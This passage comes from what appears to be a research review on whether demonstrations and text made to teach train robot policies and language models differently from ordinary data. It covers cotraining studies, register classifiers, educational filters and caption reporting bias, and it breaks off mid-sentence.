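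In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing demonstrations with everyday activity. They trained robot policies on a small set of robot demonstrations, alone or combined with one of two human datasets. Across six tasks, the policies succeeded 41.5 percent of the time with 28 hours of people cooking naturally, 19.4 percent with 145 hours of demonstrations from EgoDex, and 12.0 percent with no human data.

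Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of scenes, which seems a more likely explanation than intent. Other details had effects of a similar size. When they kept the cooking videos but estimated the hand positions from a single camera, success fell to 24.7 percent. In a test on one task, a badly matched camera image removed the benefit of the human data. The cooks were also being observed, since four or five other cameras filmed them besides the one on their heads.

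### Everyday breadth and purpose-made precision

Several of these studies found that broad everyday data works best alongside a small amount of data made for the robot's own task. Lin and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to cut open a taped box and take out a bouquet. They ran 10 trials for each version of the training.

| Training before the final robot demonstrations | Successes out of 10 |
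|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| EgoWild only | 2 |
| Task-specific data only | 4 |
| Both | 7 |
| Both, with 10 corrections added at the end | 9 |

The task-specific data consisted of about 11 hours of human demonstrations and less than an hour of robot demonstrations, so each hour of it helped far more than an hour of EgoWild. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that a robot could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88, but only if it had first been trained on both the large video collection and their smaller, matched dataset. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports that neither eight hours of diverse human data nor human data matched to the robot's task helped much alone, but using both improved performance.

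We can't tell from this how much the intent to teach contributed, because the task-specific demonstrators also worked in recreated layouts of the robot's workspace, and some wore the same gloves and used the same cameras as the robot's operators. *Ego4WAM* (2026) tries to separate how closely the human data matches the robot, how long the data lasts, how varied the tasks are and whether action labels are included, but it does not treat intent as a separate factor.

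The ten corrections in the last row may be the most teacher-like data in any of these studies. An operator watched the policy, took over when it went wrong and showed it how to recover. Like the father with the shoelaces, she chose what to show based on the learner's mistakes. However, the gain was only two trials in ten. The corrections also covered situations that no earlier demonstration had reached, so they might have helped just as much if she had recorded them without intending to teach.

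The comparisons that come closest to the question of intent all changed something else as well:

| Study | Comparison | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Human video or robot data, 5,000 hours each | Error on new tasks 0.0204 or 0.0254 | Body, camera, number of trajectories, variety |
| Li and colleagues | Natural cooking or EgoDex | Success 41.5% or 19.4% | Scenes, cameras, tasks, hours |
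| Lin and colleagues | EgoWild or EgoDex | Lower error with EgoWild | Sites, objects, head movement |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mixed sources or EgoDex alone | Wrist error 2.8 to 5.7 times higher with EgoDex alone | Variety, exposure to robot data |

EgoDex does worse in all three comparisons that include it, but this is weak evidence that purpose-made demonstrations are poor training data, because EgoDex is only one dataset and has little variety of setting. Li and colleagues also point out that people who record demonstrations in a laboratory often adjust their movements to resemble a robot's. They are adapting to the learner, which is teaching in one sense, but the result looks nothing like the exaggeration people use when they teach each other.

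### Estimating skill instead of intent

If the records don't reveal intent, a researcher might hope to infer it from how each demonstrator differs from the rest. Methods already exist for a similar problem, learning from people of mixed ability. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present one called IRLEED. It gives each person *i* two numbers of her own:

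P(action | situation, person *i*) ∝ exp(βᵢ × Q computed from R + εᵢ)

R is the reward function everyone is supposed to be pursuing. The bias εᵢ describes how person *i*'s idea of the reward differs from R, and the precision βᵢ measures how reliably she picks good actions. The method estimates all of these together, and people with higher precision have more influence on the estimate of R. Its predecessor, ILEED, builds on behavior cloning and treats each demonstrator as a noisy version of an expert, without a separate bias.

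These numbers measure how well someone performs the task. A teacher will receive values for both, but we can't tell from them that she is teaching. In the lawn example, a teacher can look like someone who likes grass when grass is allowed, and like an unusually careful walker when it is forbidden. The method would therefore record her intent to teach as a bias in the first case and as skill in the second.

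In the tile game, the method would probably miss the teaching and also give less weight to the people who were trying hardest to make the reward clear. Someone who steps back and forth over a safe tile is taking a strange route to the goal. If the method attributes this to imprecision, it reduces her influence on R.

If most demonstrators are teaching and all repeat the same gesture for the learner's benefit, the method may also treat that gesture as part of the task. The reward R and each demonstrator's bias εᵢ enter the formula only as a sum, so adding a liking for grass to R and subtracting it from everyone's bias changes none of the predictions. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that other rewards can fit the data as well as the true one.

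A third parameter, κ, could represent the weight a person puts on informing the learner, but it would be as hard to separate from ordinary tastes as in the lawn example. Even without κ, IRLEED requires knowing which trajectories came from the same person, and many public datasets may not record that.

### What a clone does with a mixed dataset

Behavior cloning makes no attempt to explain anyone, so a mixture of intents affects it more directly. Suppose 30 percent of the trajectories in a dataset are teaching demonstrations with an average of 1.38 revisits, the figure for people told to show in the tile game, and the rest have 0.10, the figure for people just playing. A clone that reproduces the data faithfully will average

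0.3 × 1.38 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.48

revisits. That is almost five times the ordinary rate, and 86 percent of the revisits come from the lessons.

How the clone reaches this average depends on how much history it sees. For simplicity, suppose all the revisits happen at one tile. People in the dataset then leave that tile 1.48 times per trajectory on average and come back 0.48 times. A clone that sees only its current position goes back with probability 0.48 / 1.48, or 33 percent, every time it leaves, no matter how many times it has already returned.

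A clone that remembers its own path behaves more like either a teacher or someone acting ordinarily. If the number of revisits in each group follows a Poisson distribution, a trajectory with at least one revisit has a 77 percent chance of being a teaching demonstration. After its first revisit, the clone will therefore tend to keep acting like a teacher, even when nobody is there to learn.

In the tile game this would only waste time, but a robot that goes back to pour again may overfill the cup. The rates for robot data are unknown and could be much lower, because these figures come from people teaching other people on a screen. The calculation shows how cloning would behave at whatever rates a dataset has.

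### Filtering, reweighting and labeling

An engineer who wants ordinary execution can remove the trajectories that seem to be lessons, give them less weight, or keep every trajectory and label it as a lesson or as ordinary. With labels, the policy learns to predict the action from both the situation and the label, and the engineer sets the label to "ordinary" at deployment.

The next table gives the average number of revisits under each remedy, first with perfect knowledge of who was teaching and then with the accuracy of Milli and Dragan's models in the tile game (70.0 percent for people told to teach and 89.7 percent for the others). It makes the pessimistic assumption that lessons the classifier misses contain as many revisits as those it detects.

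| Remedy | Revisits, intent known | Revisits, intent guessed | Trajectories kept when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 | 100% |
| Remove lessons | 0.10 | 0.26 | 72% |
| Give lessons a quarter of the weight | 0.22 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Label lessons, request "ordinary" | 0.10 | 0.26 | 100% |

Filtering is the simplest approach, and it may be good enough for a large dataset in which teaching demonstrations and ordinary work cover the same situations. However, a quarter of the data it removes here is ordinary behavior. It could also remove the only examples of a rare but important step, since a teacher would most want to show such steps.

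Reweighting keeps those examples, but it is a crude correction. Cloning fits the actions recorded in each situation, so in situations that only teachers reached, the clone copies the teachers' actions regardless of their weight. In other situations, the clone still acts like a teacher some of the time.

Labeling seems the best of the three options when the labels are reliable, because the model can learn what a drawer looks like from all the recordings and still keep the two styles apart. It also keeps the teaching demonstrations available to anyone who wants to infer rewards, for whom they are the most valuable part of the data. There is some evidence that policies use the words attached to a trajectory. Yuan and colleagues found that detailed captions led to lower errors than captions of one verb and one noun. Captions could also include a phrase such as "demonstrating for a learner", as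 long as nobody later rewrites them from the video alone.

Labels can fail in the same way as an intent classifier. If every teaching demonstration comes from a tidy laboratory and all the ordinary footage comes from cluttered homes, a robot given the label "ordinary" in a tidy laboratory faces a combination it never saw in training. It may respond to the setting and ignore the label. An engineer can check for this by running the policy in the same scene with each label and measuring whether the robot's movements change.

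Ordinary execution may not be the right style to request, either. Novices trained to teach a robot gave more uniform demonstrations, and policies cloned from those were much more successful. If "teaching" in a dataset means careful demonstrations of that kind, an engineer might get better results by requesting the teaching style, but she would have to test both.

### Two instructions, one set of people

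An experiment could settle much of this by using the two instructions from the grid studies, to do a task and to show it, with physical tasks and a robot as the learner. Each person would receive both instructions, in an order that varied between people. Everyone would know that the recordings would train a robot, since the researchers would have to tell them. The pay and everything else about the sessions would stay the same.

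Half the sessions could use a head camera and bare hands, and the other half a teleoperated arm, because the arm may limit how much operators can teach. A third request, to do the task normally while someone watches, would help separate the effect of teaching from the effect of being watched. The researchers should keep pauses, inspections and failed attempts in the recordings, at least until they have measured them.

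They would then train a separate policy on each person's recordings under each request, and compare the policies within each person. They should compare them first with equal numbers of trajectories and then with equal hours, since lessons probably take longer. They would also need many more trials than robot studies usually run. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 50 to 60 percent requires nearly 400 trials per condition, and more to account for differences between people.

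If the policies trained on "show" recordings did clearly better or worse, collectors would have a strong reason to record the instructions they give people. If the movements differed but success did not, intent would matter mainly for style, and a label or filter could handle it. If even the movements were the same, labeling robot data by whether people were asked to teach would be of little use. Whatever the result, researchers could use the recordings to test intent detectors. Each person would appear under both requests in the same room, so a detector could not infer the request from the camera or the person's body.

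## Web text: recognizing what was written to instruct

People often move without meaning to communicate, but nearly all public text is written for a reader. Royka and colleagues' test for movement flags actions that make little sense unless someone is watching, so applied to text it would flag almost every web page. An advertisement, a complaint and a recipe are all meant for somebody, but probably only the recipe is meant to teach the reader how to do something.

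Ordinary behavior in text includes writing with an aim other than teaching, such as persuading, chatting or telling a story. It also includes the text people leave behind as they act, such as search queries, activity logs and commit histories, which record programmers' changes to software. Someone who searches for "boiler leaking from bottom" wants the leak to stop and isn't informing anyone about boilers. Commit histories are less clear-cut, because programmers usually attach a message to each change for their colleagues. A reader learns very little from "Fix login bug" but can learn a lot from three paragraphs on why the bug occurred.

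By-products of action are mostly easy to recognize, since a query log looks nothing like an article and whoever collected it knows its source. Teaching is much harder to separate from the other things people write for readers.

### Sorting pages by register

A register is a variety of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as instructions, news or discussion. Linguists have labeled web pages by register for decades, and their labels are the closest thing web text has to a record of its purpose.

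Most English work relies on CORE, the Corpus of Online Registers of English. Its compilers found pages by searching Google for very common three-word phrases, to avoid picking pages to fit categories chosen in advance. Four crowd workers read each page and answered a series of questions to choose its register. A label counted if at least two of them agreed.

Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, combined the English pages with hand-labeled pages in 15 other languages, 72,504 pages in total. They simplified the scheme to 25 labels (nine main classes and 16 subclasses). They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa Large, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, to predict the labels from the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each page.

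The classifier gives each label its own probability, so a page can receive several labels or none. A page that receives a subclass, such as "recipe", also receives the main class above it, "how-to or instructions". The researchers tried cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7, and the model card, TurkuNLP's *Web register classification (multilingual model)*, lists 0.40 as the best for English. A page with a probability of 0.62 for how-to and 0.45 for persuasion would get both labels at that cutoff, but only the how-to label at 0.5.

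*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) applies this classifier to HPLT v2, a web collection for training language models. The table gives the English shares at the 0.4 cutoff. The last column is a rough judgment, not a measurement.

| Main class | Subclasses | Share | Written to teach? |
|---|---|---|---|
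| Informational description | Encyclopedia article, research article, description of a thing or person, FAQ, legal terms | 27.1% | Sometimes |
| Narrative | News report, sports report, narrative blog | 18.1% | Rarely |
| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell, editorial | 10.8% | Rarely, though it may look that way |
| Interactive discussion | None | 6.5% | Some of the answers |
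| Opinion | Review, opinion blog, sermon, advice | 5.4% | Some advice and sermons |
| Machine-translated | None | 3.3% | Depends on the original |
| How-to or instructions | Recipe | 1.8% | Usually |
| Lyrical | None | 0.5% | Rarely |
| Spoken | Interview | 0.2% | Sometimes |
| More than one label | | 23.6% | Mixed |
| No label | | 2.5% | Unknown |

Most of the web text written to teach is probably outside how-to pages. If only one in ten of the informational descriptions was written to teach, those pages would outnumber all the pages labeled purely as how-to. The proportion depends on how we distinguish teaching from informing. A good encyclopedia article on tides clearly teaches, while a train timetable informs people without teaching them much. The register scheme was not designed to make this distinction, and it puts both encyclopedia articles and legal notices under informational description.

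The 1.8 percent also leaves out pages that combine instructions with something else. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 100 billion tokens of how-to text in a less filtered version of the same collection, and about 70 billion tokens labeled as both how-to and informational description. If the 100 billion excludes the 70 billion, adding this one combination makes how-to text 1.7 times as common as the pure pages suggest. If the 100 billion includes it, the factor is at least 3.3. Pages and tokens are different units, but applying these factors to the 1.8 percent gives a very rough range of 3 to 6 percent.

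The table provides little information about text that people leave behind as they act, because the cleaning rules remove most of it. Burchell and colleagues discarded pages with fewer than 500 characters and pages that averaged fewer than five words per segment, so a shopping list or a raw activity log would rarely be kept. They also left out tables and comment sections, which must have removed some teaching, such as a reader's correction underneath a recipe.

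### How far to trust a how-to label

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these classifiers as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of right labels that are found). On all 25 labels, the multilingual classifier averages 77 percent across its five training languages and 72 percent in English. On the nine main classes, it scores 75 percent in English. These averages count every label decision equally, so common classes influence them most. Henriksson and colleagues report that how-to and opinion pages score below average, while narrative and machine-translated pages score highest.

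A made-up example shows what a score of about 70 percent would mean for a rare class. Suppose 3 percent of pages are how-to, and the classifier finds 70 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would label 3.07 percent of pages as how-to, which is almost exactly the true share. But nearly a third of those labels would be wrong, and 30 percent of the real how-to pages would be missing. The shares in the table could therefore be about right even if a training set built from the how-to label contained a lot of other text.

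More data and larger models did not raise the scores much, which suggests that many pages are hard for anyone to label. At least three of the four crowd workers agreed on only 69 percent of the English pages. Henriksson and colleagues also removed the 24 percent of pages whose labels a program flagged as doubtful. A classifier trained and tested on the remaining pages scored 91 percent. This overstates how well register classification could work, because the program flags labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions and so tends to remove the pages that classifiers get wrong. On the full set of pages, the classifier trained on the cleaned data scored only 59 percent.

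Even a perfect score would mean only that the classifier agreed with the annotators, who could not ask the writers what they intended. The experiments on recognizing teaching from xylophone strokes had the same limitation. It may matter less for text because writers can say that they are explaining something, although they can also say this when their aim is to sell a product.

### Useful for teaching, or written to teach

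Developers of language models often filter web text by educational value instead of register. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024. The company had the language model Llama 3 70B score about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to reproduce the scores, and kept the pages that the classifier rated 3 or higher. Under the scoring prompt, pages earned points for relevance to school curricula, clear writing and resemblance to textbooks or tutorials. A page earned the top score only if it was well suited to teaching at roughly grade-school level.

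DCLM, a training-data research project from the same year, used examples instead of scores. It trained a simple word-based classifier to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of text chosen as good examples: answers to instructions, many of them written by GPT-4, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. It then kept the tenth of web pages that most resembled these examples. The forum answers are teaching demonstrations, but because the classifier relies on words, it can also select pages that use similar vocabulary but weren't written to teach.

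Both filters estimate how useful a page would be to a learner, but a useful page may not have been written to teach. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruits or vegetables, because imported vegetables were subject to a duty. The Court explained that tomatoes are botanically fruits but are vegetables in everyday speech, because people eat them with dinner and not as dessert. A teacher could build a good lesson on word meanings around the opinion. The justices were settling a tariff dispute, though they may also have meant to teach to some degree, since judges write partly to guide later courts.

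Suppose someone posts six terse steps for resetting a discontinued router. His only reason for writing them is to help a stranger do it. The post would earn few points from the FineWeb-Edu prompt because it has nothing to do with any school curriculum and doesn't read like a textbook. It would probably earn even fewer if he got two steps in the wrong order, though he would be trying to teach just as much.

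Educational filters probably raise the share of teaching text, because people who want to teach tend to write clearly about things worth learning. Suppose 10 percent of pages were written to teach, and a filter keeps 30 percent of those and 6 percent of the rest. The share of teaching pages then rises from 10 to about 36 percent. But most of the pages the filter keeps were still written for some other purpose, and it discards 70 percent of the teaching pages.

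Later datasets have started to separate these qualities. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combines several quality classifiers, so it can keep a page that one of them rates poorly. WebOrganizer (2025) labels topic and format separately, and "tutorial or how-to guide" is one of its 24 formats. Essential-Web (2025) has separate labels for subject, document type, depth of reasoning and the level of education a page requires. With labels like these, an engineer can keep the router post because it is a tutorial, whatever its educational score. But language models assigned the labels by reading the pages, so a page labeled "tutorial" looks like one, but its author may not have meant to teach.

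### Reading intent from a model's hidden states

A language model may also encode something about a writer's purpose that none of these labels capture. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested this with 60 pairs of messages, each pair about a different object the sender had made. In one message the sender wanted the object recognized as an accomplishment, and in the other they wanted it evaluated critically. Both messages ended identically, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the words before that differed, and in them the sender either expressed pride or asked for blunt criticism.

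Just before each model would have replied, Kwon recorded its hidden state, the set of numbers the model computes internally from the text so far. Kwon then trained a linear probe, which classifies messages using a weighted sum of those numbers. Each intent had eight phrasings, and Kwon tested the probe only on phrasings left out of its training data.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right 74 percent of the time at layer 6 and 100 percent at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words was right 48 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The probe also reached 100 percent in the other five models. It reached 99 percent in two models that Kwon tested before instruction tuning, which suggests that they learned the distinction during pretraining.

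In a harder version, the senders only implied what they wanted. Mentioning that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother implied a wish for appreciation, while mentioning that it was going into a portfolio implied a wish for scrutiny. The probe was still right 87 to 95 percent of the time across the six models. Word counts alone reached 65 percent, so vocabulary could explain part of that result.

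This is encouraging for detecting teaching, but Kwon contrasts two responses a sender might want, and neither sender is trying to teach. A direction in the hidden state that separates pride from a request for criticism may not separate a tutorial from an advertisement. Kwon also wrote the messages so that the context would reveal the intent. Web pages often lose their context when a crawler copies the text, and a probe cannot recover a purpose that the remaining text doesn't indicate.

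Kwon read the hidden state at the point where the model was about to answer, but a web page has no such point, so a researcher would have to choose where to read it. The probe shows how the model interpreted a message, which may not be what the sender meant. If a seller disguises an advertisement as a lesson and the model interprets it as one, the probe will give the wrong result.

The design could be adapted, though. The words "Water off, trap out, blockage cleared, trap back on" could come from a plumber's record of a morning's work or from a reply to a tenant who asked how to unblock a sink. A researcher could write many such pairs, vary the lines before them and test the probe on phrasings and trades absent from its training data. The probe would then have to work on real pages whose writers had stated their purpose.

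A probe may also be worth trying where asking a model is not enough, because a model's written answer can leave out something that its hidden state contains. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, represented the two intents almost perfectly, yet it offered unrequested feedback in about a third of its replies to senders who only wanted recognition.

### Where text detectors go wrong

Marketing is probably the text most often mistaken for instruction. A mattress company's guide to choosing a mattress may contain sound advice, and its writer may want readers to learn from it, but only if they end up buying a mattress. In HPLT v2, pages labeled only as persuasion outnumber pages labeled only as how-to by six to one. Even if a "How to choose" heading were three times as likely to appear on a how-to page as on a persuasion page, two-thirds of the pages with that heading across the two groups would be persuasion.

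Henriksson and colleagues give the example of a web page from a campaign to eat less meat. The page has a "How to…" section and recipes, but it is labeled informational persuasion because its main purpose is to persuade. A keyword search would probably have classified it as a guide. The label is reasonable, but it leaves out that someone who follows the page's advice may well learn to cook a vegetarian meal.

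Machine-written tutorials are even harder to classify, because they can have every feature of a lesson when nobody meant to teach anything. A website owner might generate ten thousand of them to sell advertising space. A nurse might use the same system to draft a leaflet, then check it carefully and publish it to help her patients understand their medicine. One of those tutorials could match her leaflet word for word, so no detector that reads only the text could tell them apart.

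Existing labels are poorly suited to this problem. The model card describes one class as "Machine translated or generated", but the English training pages include no examples of it, so the classifier had to learn the class from other languages. Educational filters may disproportionately select machine-written tutorials, since they score clear, textbook-like prose highly and DCLM's positive examples were partly machine-written. The crawls behind HPLT v2 come mostly from 2012 to 2022, before chatbots were widely used, and Burchell and colleagues note that they removed only a limited amount of machine-generated text. A newer crawl would probably contain far more generated tutorials, so the 1.8 percent may no longer hold.

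Many human-written pages have more than one purpose. Henriksson and colleagues quote a Swedish page whose author describes the breakfast she ate before going berry-picking, then gives the recipe for the scrambled eggs. Two labels describe that page well, but they don't show where the recipe starts. The classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a page, so it would have missed the recipe if the story had been longer than that. The median English page in their data has about 800 tokens, so the classifier misses more than a third of it.

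Accuracy also drops on pages that mix registers. Classifiers trained only on single-register pages scored 55 percent on mixed pages. Classifiers trained and tested only on mixed pages scored 82 percent, so the main difficulty seems to be recognizing that a page is mixed. Labeling each passage separately would be a natural remedy.

Another shortcut is to label a whole website. Everything on a recipe site would then count as teaching, including its privacy policy and off-topic comments. A classifier trained on those labels might learn to recognize the site's menus and standard phrases, much as Cai and colleagues' classifier could distinguish robot data from human data. Burchell and colleagues found that a substantial amount of such boilerplate survived their cleaning, particularly from Wikipedia and blogging platforms.

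Page-level labels reduce this problem but don't remove it. Henriksson and colleagues identified the words that most influenced their classifier's decisions about discussion pages. Most were sensible, such as "answers" and "thread", but the list also included "cycling" and the name of a Finnish forum. They divided pages between training and test sets at random, so pages from one site could appear in both. A detector of teaching intent should instead be tested on websites that are not in its training data.

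Researchers could also adapt the experiment with two instructions to text by asking people who have just repaired something to write a note for their own records and a guide for a beginner. They could then ask for a post that persuades readers to hire the writer, since register labels handle that case worst.

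## Language-model training experiments: effects of instructional and other text

Myntti and colleagues used the register labels in HPLT v2 to train a separate language model on web pages from each register and compare the results. They chose a less filtered version of the collection, because cleaning rules may remove more of some registers than of others. Each of their 19 models had 1.71 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They then gave every model the same nine multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and general knowledge.

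The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is the broadest of the nine tests, with questions on 57 subjects such as anatomy and US politics. Guessing would score 25 percent on it. The MMLU figures are derived from two averages in the paper, one counting MMLU as a single test and the other counting each subject separately.

| Training text | Average of nine tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
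| Description of a thing or person | 45.2 | 31.0 |
| Opinion | 44.7 | 29.8 |
| How-to | 44.7 | 27.0 |
| Narrative | 44.1 | 27.4 |
| Discussion | 43.1 | 27.7 |
| News | 41.8 | 28.6 |
| Unfiltered | 45.7 | 30.7 |
| Pages labeled both how-to and informational | 46.5 | 29.1 |
| Those pages, how-to and description, in equal parts | 46.6 | 29.8 |
| The same with opinion added | 47.5 | 30.9 |
| The same with opinion and narrative added | 47.2 | 29.6 |
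| The same with opinion, narrative and discussion added | 46.4 | 30.2 |

Training on the unfiltered text gave a higher score than training on any single register, though description came within half a point. Pages with both labels scored slightly higher than the unfiltered text, as did every mixture. Only one model was trained on each dataset, so differences of half a point could easily be chance.

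The model trained on how-to text scored higher than almost all the others on PIQA, a test of choosing which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. It was among the worst on MMLU, where it scored only two points above guessing, and on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. This is probably because instructions describe what to do with objects and in what order, but contain little about subjects such as government.

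The tests may also favor how-to text because they resemble it. HellaSwag takes many of its passages from WikiHow, a website of instructions, and PIQA's creators drew on a website of do-it-yourself projects, so the how-to model had been trained on very similar writing. Myntti and colleagues also warn that particular registers could contain copies of test questions, and copies of HellaSwag's would most likely be in the how-to pages.

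Adding opinion text to the mixture raised the average score by 0.9 points, more than any other addition, and the model trained on opinion text did well on tests about social situations. This is harder to explain if models are supposed to learn best from instructional text, since most reviews and opinion blogs aren't written to teach. But people who argue about a film or a neighbor mention motives and reactions that wouldn't belong in a repair manual.

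These experiments don't isolate the effect of the writer's purpose, because registers also differ in topic. How-to pages are disproportionately about cooking, software and repairs, while news is about politics and sport. A fairer test would match pages by topic, training one model on instructions for baking sourdough and another on reviews, stories and arguments about sourdough. The models were also very small by current standards, and the benefits of each register might differ for larger ones.

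### Selecting text for educational value

Filters for educational value select useful pages, whatever their writers intended. They have mostly helped on tests that resemble school exams. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on MMLU and two science tests, and the DCLM model did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. A mix of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM kept most of both advantages.

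This suggests that a model trained only on FineWeb-Edu's textbook style misses something that more conversational text provides. It doesn't compare teaching with ordinary writing, though, since both filters favor explanatory text.

*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb, a web collection without an educational filter. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on science questions by 2.1 points in models with 240 million parameters and by 2.5 points in models with a billion. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it raised accuracy by 5.0 points in the smaller models but lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones, so testing only the smaller models would have been misleading.

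The evidence for this reversal comes from two model sizes and four tests, at least one of which has only a few dozen questions, so it does not establish a general effect of model size. But the reversal fits the DCLM results, in that the gains are most reliable on questions a science textbook would answer.

Similar filters have worked in other languages. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an educational filter gave a small Arabic model higher accuracy than a rival filter, even though it kept a fifth less text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes German models that improved as the minimum educational score rose, but only up to a point. A very strict filter presumably discards useful variety along with low-quality text.

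The closest anyone has come to selecting for the form of a lesson is probably the work of Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*. They started with pages that had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter, and had a language model judge pairs of them on six criteria. One was pedagogical structure, which means clear sequencing, accessible language, well-matched examples and little irrelevant detail. They then trained a smaller model to give each page a score *s* on each criterion, such that

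P(judge prefers page B to page A) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_A − s_B))

If one page scores two points higher than another, the judge should prefer it about 88 percent of the time. On pairs held out of training, the judge preferred the higher-scoring page 92 percent of the time.

Garrod and colleagues kept the 16 percent of pages that scored above the median for structure, accuracy and engagement. A model trained partly on these pages averaged 39.0 percent on nine tests, compared with 38.1 percent for one that used ordinary FineWeb-Edu. They also trained a model on a selection they had made by mistake, with a higher threshold for structure and lower thresholds for accuracy and engagement, and it averaged 39.6 percent.

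This seems to favor lesson-like writing slightly, but each result comes from a single training run, and the mistaken selection changed three thresholds at once. The gains were mostly on school science and HellaSwag, with almost none on MMLU. A page can also be well structured because its writer is orderly. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score from an educational classifier, so these filters may be selecting partly for tone.

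### What caption writers leave out

Filtering can only select from what people have written. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of the picture captions used to train vision-language models. They looked for four kinds of content: where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after.

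They searched for phrases such as "left of" and "under", then checked 100 matches by hand for each kind of content in each dataset, to exclude captions like "jeans under $25". In LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, they estimate that 0.1 percent of captions express a spatial relation, 1.7 percent counting, 0.1 percent negation and 0.2 percent time. For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent.

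People have good reasons to leave these things out. Someone who posts a photo from a football match writes "at the game today!" because her friends can see the crowd and don't care whether it contains 37 people. The caption "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters, and "no parrots" would baffle readers. Linguists call the result reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people mention them.

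Kamath and colleagues tested models on all four skills, and the open models scored 54 points below people on average. The models that matched pictures to captions did little better than guessing at spatial relations, and worse than guessing at negation because they ignored the word "not". Adding data and making these models larger improved counting slowly and barely affected the other three skills. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help, so the habit isn't limited to English speakers.

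The results show that a model can lack a skill because people rarely write down the relevant information, and that more of the same captions may not supply it. They don't show that current models have any of these weaknesses, because even the newest models in the study, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old. Some of those models already scored above 90 percent on spatial relations, though the best score on negation was 65 percent.

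The more lasting finding is about how instructions affect captions. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of content. For each set, the table shows how many of the 100 captions included each kind.

| Content of caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Instructions asking for all four |
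|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

COCO's instructions requested none of the four, while those for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for positions and counts. Spatial language was two to three times as frequent with those requests, but counting slightly less than doubled, although the paper describes both as increasing two to three times. When the COCO instructions were combined with a 50-word minimum, people included about twice as much spatial language and counting, but still no negation or time.

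This experiment gives more direct evidence about intent than the comparisons of web text, because the researchers changed what they asked for and kept the pictures the same. Everyone was paid to describe a picture, so the difference was in what they knew the reader needed. Specific guidance similarly helped the novices who recorded robot demonstrations for Sun and colleagues.

Whether better captions make better models is less certain. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a large dataset, so they trained a model further on existing data in which 39 percent of the examples involved counting, the share their own instructions had produced. The model's score on the counting test rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent after training on the same amount of extra data with little counting. That difference is about 19 questions out of 507, and part of the gain could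 be practice at answering counting questions, since the added examples came from a dataset of them.

### How lessons and ordinary writing omit different things

Writers tend to mention something when it tells the reader enough to be worth the effort. This is true of both lessons and ordinary writing, but they are written for different readers. Ordinary writing leaves out what is normal because readers already expect it. Kamath and colleagues repeat the well-known example that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe". A biology lesson does mention breathing, but it leaves out what the pupil already knows and much of what the teacher has stopped noticing.

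Lessons also describe what people should do, which can differ a lot from what they actually do. Suppose cooks wash their hands after touching raw chicken 60 percent of the time. In ordinary writing, people mention the washing in 1 percent of the cases where it happens, and mention its absence in 5 percent of the cases where it doesn't, perhaps because someone fell ill. Washing then makes up only

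(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 23 percent

of the mentions. Recipes that raise the subject nearly all tell the cook to wash. A model that treated either source as a record of what happens in kitchens would be wrong, in opposite directions. Mixing the sources would produce the right figure only by luck, but a model that could tell recipes from complaints could learn something true from each.

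Some information is missing from both instructional and ordinary text. A recipe writer who tells readers to crack two eggs into a bowl doesn't explain that the bowl should be the right way up, and neither does a diarist, because nearly every reader has handled bowls. A larger collection of text will not reliably fill such gaps, though video of people cooking might. Lessons also tend to omit the failed attempts that led to a method. People record some of these in forum threads and commit histories while they are still stuck, which is one reason to keep ordinary text in a training set even if the goal is a model that explains things well.

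### Telling the model where a text came from

One remedy is to tell the model each text's source. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns

P(next token | text so far)

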